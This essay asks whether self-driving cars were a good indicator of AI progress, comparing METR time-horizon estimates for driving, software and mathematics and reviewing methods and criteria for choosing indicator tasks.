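Suppose a car has one disengagement every 200 miles and drives half of those miles in the city and half on the highway. At the speeds METR assumed, 30 miles per hour in the city and 60 on the highway, the 100 city miles take 200 minutes and the 100 highway miles take 100, so the car drives for 300 minutes between disengagements. Multiplying by 0.693 gives a horizon of about 208 minutes, or nearly three and a half hours.

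The horizon for the software that Tesla sells to its customers doubled about every 20 months, while horizons in software, mathematics contests and science questions were doubling every two to six months. At those rates, Tesla's horizon would grow about 3.5-fold over three years, and even the slowest of the others would grow 64-fold.

The assumed speeds hardly affect this result. If city traffic moved at 20 miles per hour, every horizon in the series would be longer by the same factor, and the growth rate would stay the same.

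METR found no field, including driving, in which progress was clearly slower than exponential, so the slow growth in driving is not a sign of stagnation.

The gap isn't simply between tasks that involve seeing and tasks that don't. METR also looked at tests in which a model has to use a computer as a person does, by clicking and typing. In one of these tests, inaccurate mouse clicks appeared in more than 75 percent of the failures the researchers examined. Horizons for computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter than in software and reasoning, and about two years behind the leading fields, but they were growing about as fast. Driving horizons were growing more slowly.

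### What the driving figures leave out

Tesla is a questionable stand-in for driving as a whole. The data came from a website that combines surveys with two tracking apps, so Tesla owners reported it themselves, and they may have switched the system on mainly where they expected it to work. The comparison also predates almost all of Tesla's robotaxi service. METR thought Waymo was probably far ahead but found no usable Waymo figures.

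The figures Waymo does publish are hard to compare across years. In 2018 its test cars in California drove 11,017 miles per reported disengagement, which converts to a horizon of about 255 hours at 30 miles per hour. In 2026 its robotaxis in the state made a remote-assistance stop about once every 200 miles, according to the filings that Hubbard analyzed. Counting those stops as failures would give a horizon of less than five hours and wrongly suggest that Waymo's cars had become more than fifty times worse. The stops were requests for advice, whereas the 2018 figure counts disengagements that Waymo judged relevant to safety.

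Waymo's disengagement reports at least cover the same kind of event each year. The distance between disengagements grew almost ninefold from 2015 to 2018, or about one doubling a year. That is faster than Tesla's rate but only half the slowest rate in software and reasoning. The figure is rough because it covers so few years and Waymo decides what to report.

The 255 hours also show that slow growth can start from a high level. Even in 2018, Waymo's test cars had a far longer horizon by this conversion than the 50 to 200 minutes that the best models reached in software and reasoning in 2025. They still weren't ready to be taxis, because a taxi that needs rescuing on half of its long shifts is useless, whereas a programmer can discard a model's failed attempt and ask for another.

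With β at 0.6, requiring 99 percent success instead of 50 makes a model's horizon about 200 times shorter. A model that completes 100-minute software tasks half the time would reach 99 percent only on tasks of about 30 seconds. This is only an illustration, because the curve may not hold so far from 50 percent. The public held cars to something like the 99 percent standard, or a much stricter one, but judged chatbots by what they could do on a good attempt.

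METR used real-world results only for driving. Every other figure comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions or exercises. Benchmarks are usually easier than real work, partly because they take few resources to run and score, which also makes them easy to train for. Researchers may also build them mostly in fields where they expect quick progress. Some of the human times behind the figures are also rough. Thomas Kwa of METR timed himself on sample questions for one mathematics test and estimated the times for a programming test from his own practice for job interviews.

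These problems could explain part of the gap. They would have to be very large to explain all of it, because 52 percent a year and fourfold growth are far apart, and the mathematical results of 2026 are not benchmark scores.

### A narrower group of tasks

Driving improved throughout these years, but language, mathematics and software improved much faster. The survey, the canaries and METR's growth rates all support this, though they aren't independent evidence, because the same language models account for most of the fast progress in each. Together they are enough to reject the conclusion people drew from late robotaxis in 2018, that deep learning was stalling. It kept improving at translation, essays, conversation, programming and mathematics.

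Driving may still represent a smaller group of tasks, those in the physical world where a mistake can injure someone. Driverless trucks followed robotaxis by a couple of years, human surgeons still perform operations, and it took years for a large trial to show that AI worked in breast-cancer screening. But these are only a few cases, and trucks are hardly separate from cars.

These comparisons don't explain why driving was slower, but model size may be part of the reason. GPT-3 had about 1,500 times as many weights as the largest network in Waymo's scaling study, which came five years later.

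## How should a task be chosen as an indicator of AI progress?

People who judged AI by self-driving cars in 2018 chose driving because they had heard so much about it. They had not first checked whether it improved at the same pace as translation or medical imaging. Researchers have proposed more careful ways to choose an indicator task, and the earlier case of computer chess shows what can go wrong even when experts choose.

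### Easy to remember, easy to overrate

People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1973) named this habit the availability heuristic in *Availability*. They asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, but 105 people chose first place for most of them, and the typical guess was that each letter came first twice as often. Words that start with K are easier to think of than words with K in third place, such as "make". In a variant of the study, paying people for accuracy made no difference.

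The habit usually works, because common things tend to be easier to recall. It fails when something else, such as news coverage, makes examples memorable. *Availability*, from Read the Sequences, describes a 1978 study in which people thought accidents killed about as many people as disease, and that murder was more common than suicide. Disease actually killed about sixteen times as many as accidents, and suicide was twice as common as murder.

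People who wondered in 2018 how AI was progressing could not survey the whole field, so they probably thought of a few examples, largely ones that newspapers had chosen to cover. A missed launch date for self-driving cars and the death in Tempe were easy to remember. Google's translations had improved a great deal, but gradually, so there was no single event to report.

Tversky and Kahneman thought people also judge one-off events by how easily they can imagine a story that leads to them. It was very easy to imagine a coming AI winter in which the cars are late, investors lose money, and funding collapses. It is harder to imagine the cars staying late while a different use of the same technology booms. This part of their paper is speculation, though, and their experiments were about things like letters and word pairs, not opinions about technology. Availability plausibly explains why people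 took a salient task for a representative one, but these studies don't prove it.

### The fruit fly of AI

In 1965 the Soviet mathematician Alexander Kronrod, who had to justify using expensive computer time to play chess, called chess the drosophila, or fruit fly, of AI. Geneticists had learned about heredity in general by studying fruit flies, which breed quickly and are cheap to keep, and Kronrod's successors hoped to learn about intelligence in general from chess.

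In *Is chess the drosophila of artificial intelligence?*, Ensmenger (2011) explains why chess caught on as an indicator of AI progress. Chess has exact rules and a clear winner, and the mathematician Claude Shannon considered it neither trivial nor hopelessly hard. Players already had numerical ratings, so researchers could measure a program's progress from year to year. An article in the programmers' magazine Dr. Dobb's suggested computer chess as a general way to measure how far AI still was from its goals.

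These are better reasons than anyone gave for driving. But researchers also assumed that chess needed general intelligence. Herbert Simon, one of AI's founders, wrote that anyone who built a successful chess machine would seem to have "penetrated to the core of human intellectual endeavor". The Computer History Museum traces this view to a long Western tradition that treats logic as the essence of intelligence.

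The chess programs that won played differently from people. They used a procedure called minimax, which looks some moves ahead, scores each resulting position, and works backwards to choose a move. Suppose White can move a bishop or a pawn. After the bishop move, Black has two replies, which lead to positions worth +5 and −3 to White. After the pawn move, Black's replies lead to +1 and 0. The program assumes that Black will pick the reply worst for White, so the bishop move is worth −3 and the pawn move is worth 0, and the program moves the pawn. The scores come largely from counting pieces, with 1 point for a pawn and 9 for a queen.

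A faster computer can look further ahead, so it plays better chess without gaining any other ability. Shannon had expected minimax programs, which consider every move, to play slowly and badly. He preferred programs that would study only the most promising moves, as strong players do. But minimax programs kept winning tournaments, and by the 1970s researchers had almost completely abandoned the alternatives.

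IBM's Deep Blue, which could examine 200 million positions a second, beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in May 1997. The result surprised experts. McDermott (1997) admits in *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* that a year earlier he had told his AI students that computers would need many more years to challenge the best players.

Deep Blue's 1997 victory over Garry Kasparov showed that computers could play chess extremely well, but it was weak evidence about almost everything else, because searching through legal moves is of limited use for other problems. Seven years later, no vehicle finished DARPA's first desert race for self-driving vehicles. John McCarthy, a founder of AI, complained that the field had behaved like geneticists who spent decades breeding fruit flies for racing. They would have learned some science, he wrote, "but mainly we would have very fast fruit flies".

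Anson Ho of the research group Epoch AI gives a modern version of the warning in *Where's my ten minute AGI?* (2025). He cites a calculation that applies METR's approach for software to chess, converting playing strength into human working time. By this measure, the chess programs of the early 1990s would have had a time horizon of hours or even days, yet nobody thinks they could do a day's office work. Ho concedes that the conversion is speculative.

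### Scores that move together

A more careful way to choose is to look at data on many tasks and see which ones improve together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, fitted a single scale to 1,324 scores from 179 AI models on 38 benchmarks. They wanted to compare models that had never taken the same test, but their method also shows which benchmarks are typical of the set. It assumes that a model's score depends on how capable the model is and how hard the benchmark is:

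score = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100 percent. When C equals D, the score is 50 percent.

This makes it possible to compare two models that have no test in common, as an example with invented numbers shows. An old model scores 50 percent on an easy benchmark, and a new model scores 50 percent on a hard one. A third model scores 88 percent on the easy benchmark and 12 percent on the hard one. If α is 2 for both benchmarks, the third model's capability is one unit above the easy benchmark's difficulty and one unit below the hard one's, so the hard benchmark is two units harder. A score of 50 percent means that a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, so the new model is two units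 more capable than the old one.

When fitted to all the scores, the scale explained an average of 81 percent of the variation on benchmarks with more than 40 scores. It did worse on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, where Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher than predicted and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash scored lower. On GeoBench, which requires models to handle more than text, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. A reader who followed only one of these two benchmarks would have got a lopsided picture of which company was ahead.

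A task can also be a poor indicator even when its subject matter is similar to what it is meant to predict. Ho and colleagues tried to predict METR's time horizons, which come mostly from software tasks. The combined scale explained 85 percent of the variation, while SWE-bench Verified, itself a software test, predicted them worse than guessing the average. The samples were small, so the exact figures may change with more data.

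The main objection to this method is that it covers only tasks for which someone has collected scores. The 38 benchmarks lean towards mathematics and reasoning, so a benchmark that correlates well with them may still be a poor indicator of progress in nursing or driving. The method can also mislead because almost everything in AI improves with time, and two scores that both rise every year will look correlated even if one rises ten times as fast. Driving could have passed a test that checked only the direction of improvement, so the comparison has to cover the pace as well.

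A change in the pace of AI progress is hard to detect even with dozens of benchmarks. When Ho and colleagues tested their method on simulated data, it usually detected a doubling in the speed of progress within two or three months, but it also detected an acceleration in 38 percent of the simulations that had none. In 2018, people were trying to infer a slowdown from one bad year in Waymo's disengagement reports.

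### Capabilities that others need

In *Artificial Canaries*, Cremer and Whittlestone (2021) look for causes of later progress instead of correlations. Like Etzioni, they call their warning signs canaries, but they propose a procedure for finding them. Experts from several fields list milestones on the way to some event, such as human-level AI. They draw an arrow from one milestone to another if progress on the first would allow progress on the second. They then pick out the milestones with many outgoing arrows, or those that everything later depends on.

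To illustrate the procedure, Cremer and Whittlestone drew a map based on interviews with 25 experts about what machine learning still lacked. One chain runs from handling abstract concepts, to accounting for unseen things such as another person's intentions, to reasoning about causes. Another milestone is the ability to break an input into separate parts and recombine them. They suggest this ability as a canary, or early warning sign, because arrows lead from it to grammar, mathematical reasoning, concept formation and flexible memory.

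Driving would probably not be a good early indicator of AI progress. It depends on many other capabilities, because a car has to see, predict what others will do, and plan. But hardly any capabilities depend on driving, since a machine doesn't need to drive before it can translate or prove theorems. Success at driving is therefore evidence that several other capabilities exist, but a car may drive badly because it lacks only one of them. Image recognition in 2012 would have been a better early indicator, because the same training methods soon worked for speech and translation.

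The procedure's weakness is that somebody has to know where to draw the map's arrows. Cremer and Whittlestone describe their map as far from definitive and expect maps to change as research continues. They argue that researchers already rely on private maps when they decide what to work on, and that a group of experts will do better than one person guessing. They would also accept some false alarms to avoid missing a real warning.

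AI's progress in mathematics suggests that the problem may be worse than they allow. On their map, mathematical reasoning depends on the ability to separate and recombine parts. AI systems now prove famous conjectures, so either neural networks acquired that ability without many people noticing, or they never needed it. Either way, the ability was of little use as a canary.

### Signs that people can always dispute

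Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, doubts that people will ever agree on a sign that AGI is close. His 2017 essay *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* starts with a 1968 experiment in which groups of three students filled out a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of the eight groups did nothing. Students who were alone responded 75 percent of the time, while those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10 percent of the time.

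Yudkowsky's explanation is that people are afraid of looking foolish. Smoke under a door is better evidence of a fire than an alarm, since most alarms are false. But once an alarm rings, everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so they can leave without embarrassment.

He argues that AI will give many signs of progress but no clear warning. When a machine does something impressive, people can conclude either that AI has advanced or that the task was easier than they had thought. The first impressive tasks that machines master will tend to be the ones whose difficulty people had most overestimated. He thinks we mostly learned from Deep Blue that chess was easier than we had thought. AlphaGo impressed him more because its methods were fairly general, but he accepts that others could dispute this.

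Yudkowsky offers a way to test people who say that AGI is far away. At a conference, he asked a panel of well-known researchers to name "the least impressive accomplishment" that they were very confident AI would not manage within two years. After a silence, two answered. One named a robot that puts away the dishes from a dishwasher without breaking any. The other named a score of 80 or 90 percent on questions like Etzioni's puzzle about the trophy and the suitcase. The second forecast seems to have held, since GPT-2 still scored 71 percent in 2019. But Yudkowsky was more interested in the silence, because he thought people who can rule things out for decades should have had a two-year forecast ready.

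The best objection is that a sign can be good evidence even if people disagree about it, so a reader can update her own beliefs without waiting for everyone else. One commenter on the essay pointed out that people respond to fire alarms partly because they practised as children, so researchers could choose a somewhat arbitrary achievement in advance and practise acting on it.

The history of robotaxis mostly supports Yudkowsky. Brooks defined a driverless taxi service in writing in 2018, but when Waymo's cars arrived, he found reasons to doubt that they met his definition. The definition still helped by narrowing the dispute to whether remote help and slightly inconvenient pick-up points matter, which is much easier to discuss than whether AI is stalling.

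### Five criteria

These cases and methods suggest five things to look for in an indicator task:

1. It improves at about the same pace as the other tasks one cares about.
2. It depends on methods that those tasks also use.
3. Little besides the AI's ability can hold it up.
4. People have defined success in advance and stick to the definition.
5. A company would find it hard to stage a good result.

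The table applies them to chess, driving and the two main yardsticks of 2025 and 2026. The grades are rough judgments.

| Criterion | Chess, 1997 | Driving, 2018 | METR's software tasks, 2026 | Open problems in mathematics, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same pace as other tasks | Poor | Poor | Good for some computer work, unknown for most jobs | Good for some computer work, unknown for most jobs |
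| Shared methods | Poor | Fair | Good | Good |
| Few other causes of delay | Good | Poor | Good | Good |
| Fixed definition | Good | Poor | Good | Good |
| Hard to stage | Fair | Good for a public service, poor for a demonstration | Fair | Good, if someone also counts the failures |

Driving is a poor indicator of the pace of AI progress because, by METR's figures, AI has improved much more slowly at driving than at software and reasoning. Its methods were only partly representative of AI in 2018, when neural networks handled most of the perception but engineers still wrote most of the planning by hand. Driving also fails as an indicator because factors other than AI could cause delays. A company with an excellent car still had to prove that it was safe and get a permit. "Self-driving" was also poorly defined, and people used it to mean different kinds of cars.

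Driving can be a better test than a benchmark because it can be harder to fake. A company can easily stage one impressive trip, as with the beer truck and its escort of police cars and tow trucks. Faking a service that gives thousands of strangers rides every day would be far harder, because the passengers choose the destinations and film the mistakes, and nobody can train a car on traffic that hasn't happened yet. A benchmark's questions are fixed, and they stop being useful once models can answer nearly all of them.

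Driving also reveals rare failures that barely affect an average score, and there are crash records for human drivers to compare with. According to *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021), researchers historically designed benchmarks to show how useful a method was in practical applications, not to measure AI in general.

### Software and mathematics

Programming now plays some of the role that driving did in 2018, at least among specialists. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), researchers said what evidence would change their minds about AI taking over AI research. Coding ability was the most concrete near-term sign they named, and several cited METR's time horizons.

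METR warns against reading too much into the time horizons in its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude, so a model that can handle a day of programming might manage only minutes of something else. The tasks are also tidier than real work, because they come with complete instructions and a computer can score the results. METR timed skilled people who were new to the material, so a two-hour task is one that would take two hours for a new hire, not for someone who already knows the code.

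Ho gives two examples of what this leaves out. In spring 2025, the best models had a horizon of about an hour on METR's tasks. But on OSWorld, a test of simple computer chores that typically take people under two minutes, the best systems succeeded only a little over 40 percent of the time. Writing an email also takes much less than an hour, and models write fluently. But a good reply often depends on an earlier conversation or on what the sender wants, and the model has no access to either.

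METR is also running out of tasks long enough to measure the newest models. In May 2026, when it added a result for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

A model can also score well on software tasks and still fall short of doing useful work. METR found that models did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when METR judged their work as a whole instead of scoring it automatically.

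Asking programmers how much AI helps them is unreliable. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview with a METR researcher, the host mentions another METR study in which open-source developers were bad at estimating how much AI had helped them.

Counting code could mislead people too. Suppose AI doubled the amount of code programmers wrote without doubling the number of products they released. Much of the extra code might have little value, or testing a product, deciding what it should do and finding customers might still take as long as before. If testing and selling were the obstacle, software releases would be somewhat like robotaxi launches, which can be late even when the technology is improving quickly.

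Mathematics avoids several of these problems. An AI can attempt a proof without a permit, and no one gets hurt if the proof is wrong. A computer can check every step, so there is little room to dispute whether the proof is correct. Solving a famous open problem is also harder to fake than a benchmark score, because there was no published answer for the model to learn. Companies can still announce their successes and keep quiet about their failures, so counting how many problems on a fixed list have been solved, such as djbinder's hundred most-discussed problems, is more informative than a series of press releases.

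These same advantages make mathematics a risky guide to other work. A system that can easily check its own answers can make thousands of attempts and keep the one that works, which a surgeon or a car in traffic can't do. A task with few outside causes of delay is good for measuring what AI can do, but progress on it will tend to come sooner than on tasks with many such causes. Anyone who wants to predict changes in hospitals needs to watch some hospital tasks too.

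### The opposite mistake

In 2018 the most visible use of AI, self-driving cars, was progressing slowly, and people concluded that the whole field was slow. In 2026 the most visible uses are progressing very fast, and people may wrongly conclude that all of AI is. The availability heuristic, judging by the examples that come to mind most easily, would produce both mistakes, since a proof of the Riemann hypothesis is at least as memorable as a delayed self-driving taxi.

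METR researcher David Rein accepts part of this criticism. In the AXRP interview, he says METR chose software partly because it matters for the risks METR studies, partly because AI companies concentrate on it, and partly because success is easy to check. He raises the objection that AI may be much worse at work companies have not concentrated on, and he considers this a legitimate concern. But he says that if the methods that work for software are general, companies may be able to apply them to other work fairly easily once they have a commercial reason to. He says it is still an open question how far this is true.

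A stronger reply is that software can speed up progress elsewhere. Driving had hardly any outgoing arrows on the kind of map that Cremer and Whittlestone propose. Programming has an important one, because AI research consists largely of writing and running code. One researcher interviewed about automating AI research said that a system able to write 10,000 correct lines of code could rewrite most of PyTorch, the software that many researchers use to build neural networks. If AI speeds up its own development, progress in programming may be an early sign of progress in seemingly unrelated fields.

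This reply is sound, but it doesn't establish how long the other fields will take. That depends on whether a field is merely behind or also improving more slowly. Suppose AI's time horizon in some field is a hundred times shorter than in software today. It would need between six and seven doublings to reach the present software level. That would take a little over two years if the horizon doubled every four months, but about eleven years if it doubled every 20 months, as METR found for Tesla's driving software.

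By METR's figures, AI was behind in computer use but not improving more slowly there, so people who expected it to catch up had good reason to. In driving, it was both behind and improving more slowly. METR has not published a starting level or growth rate for most jobs, such as nursing or plumbing.
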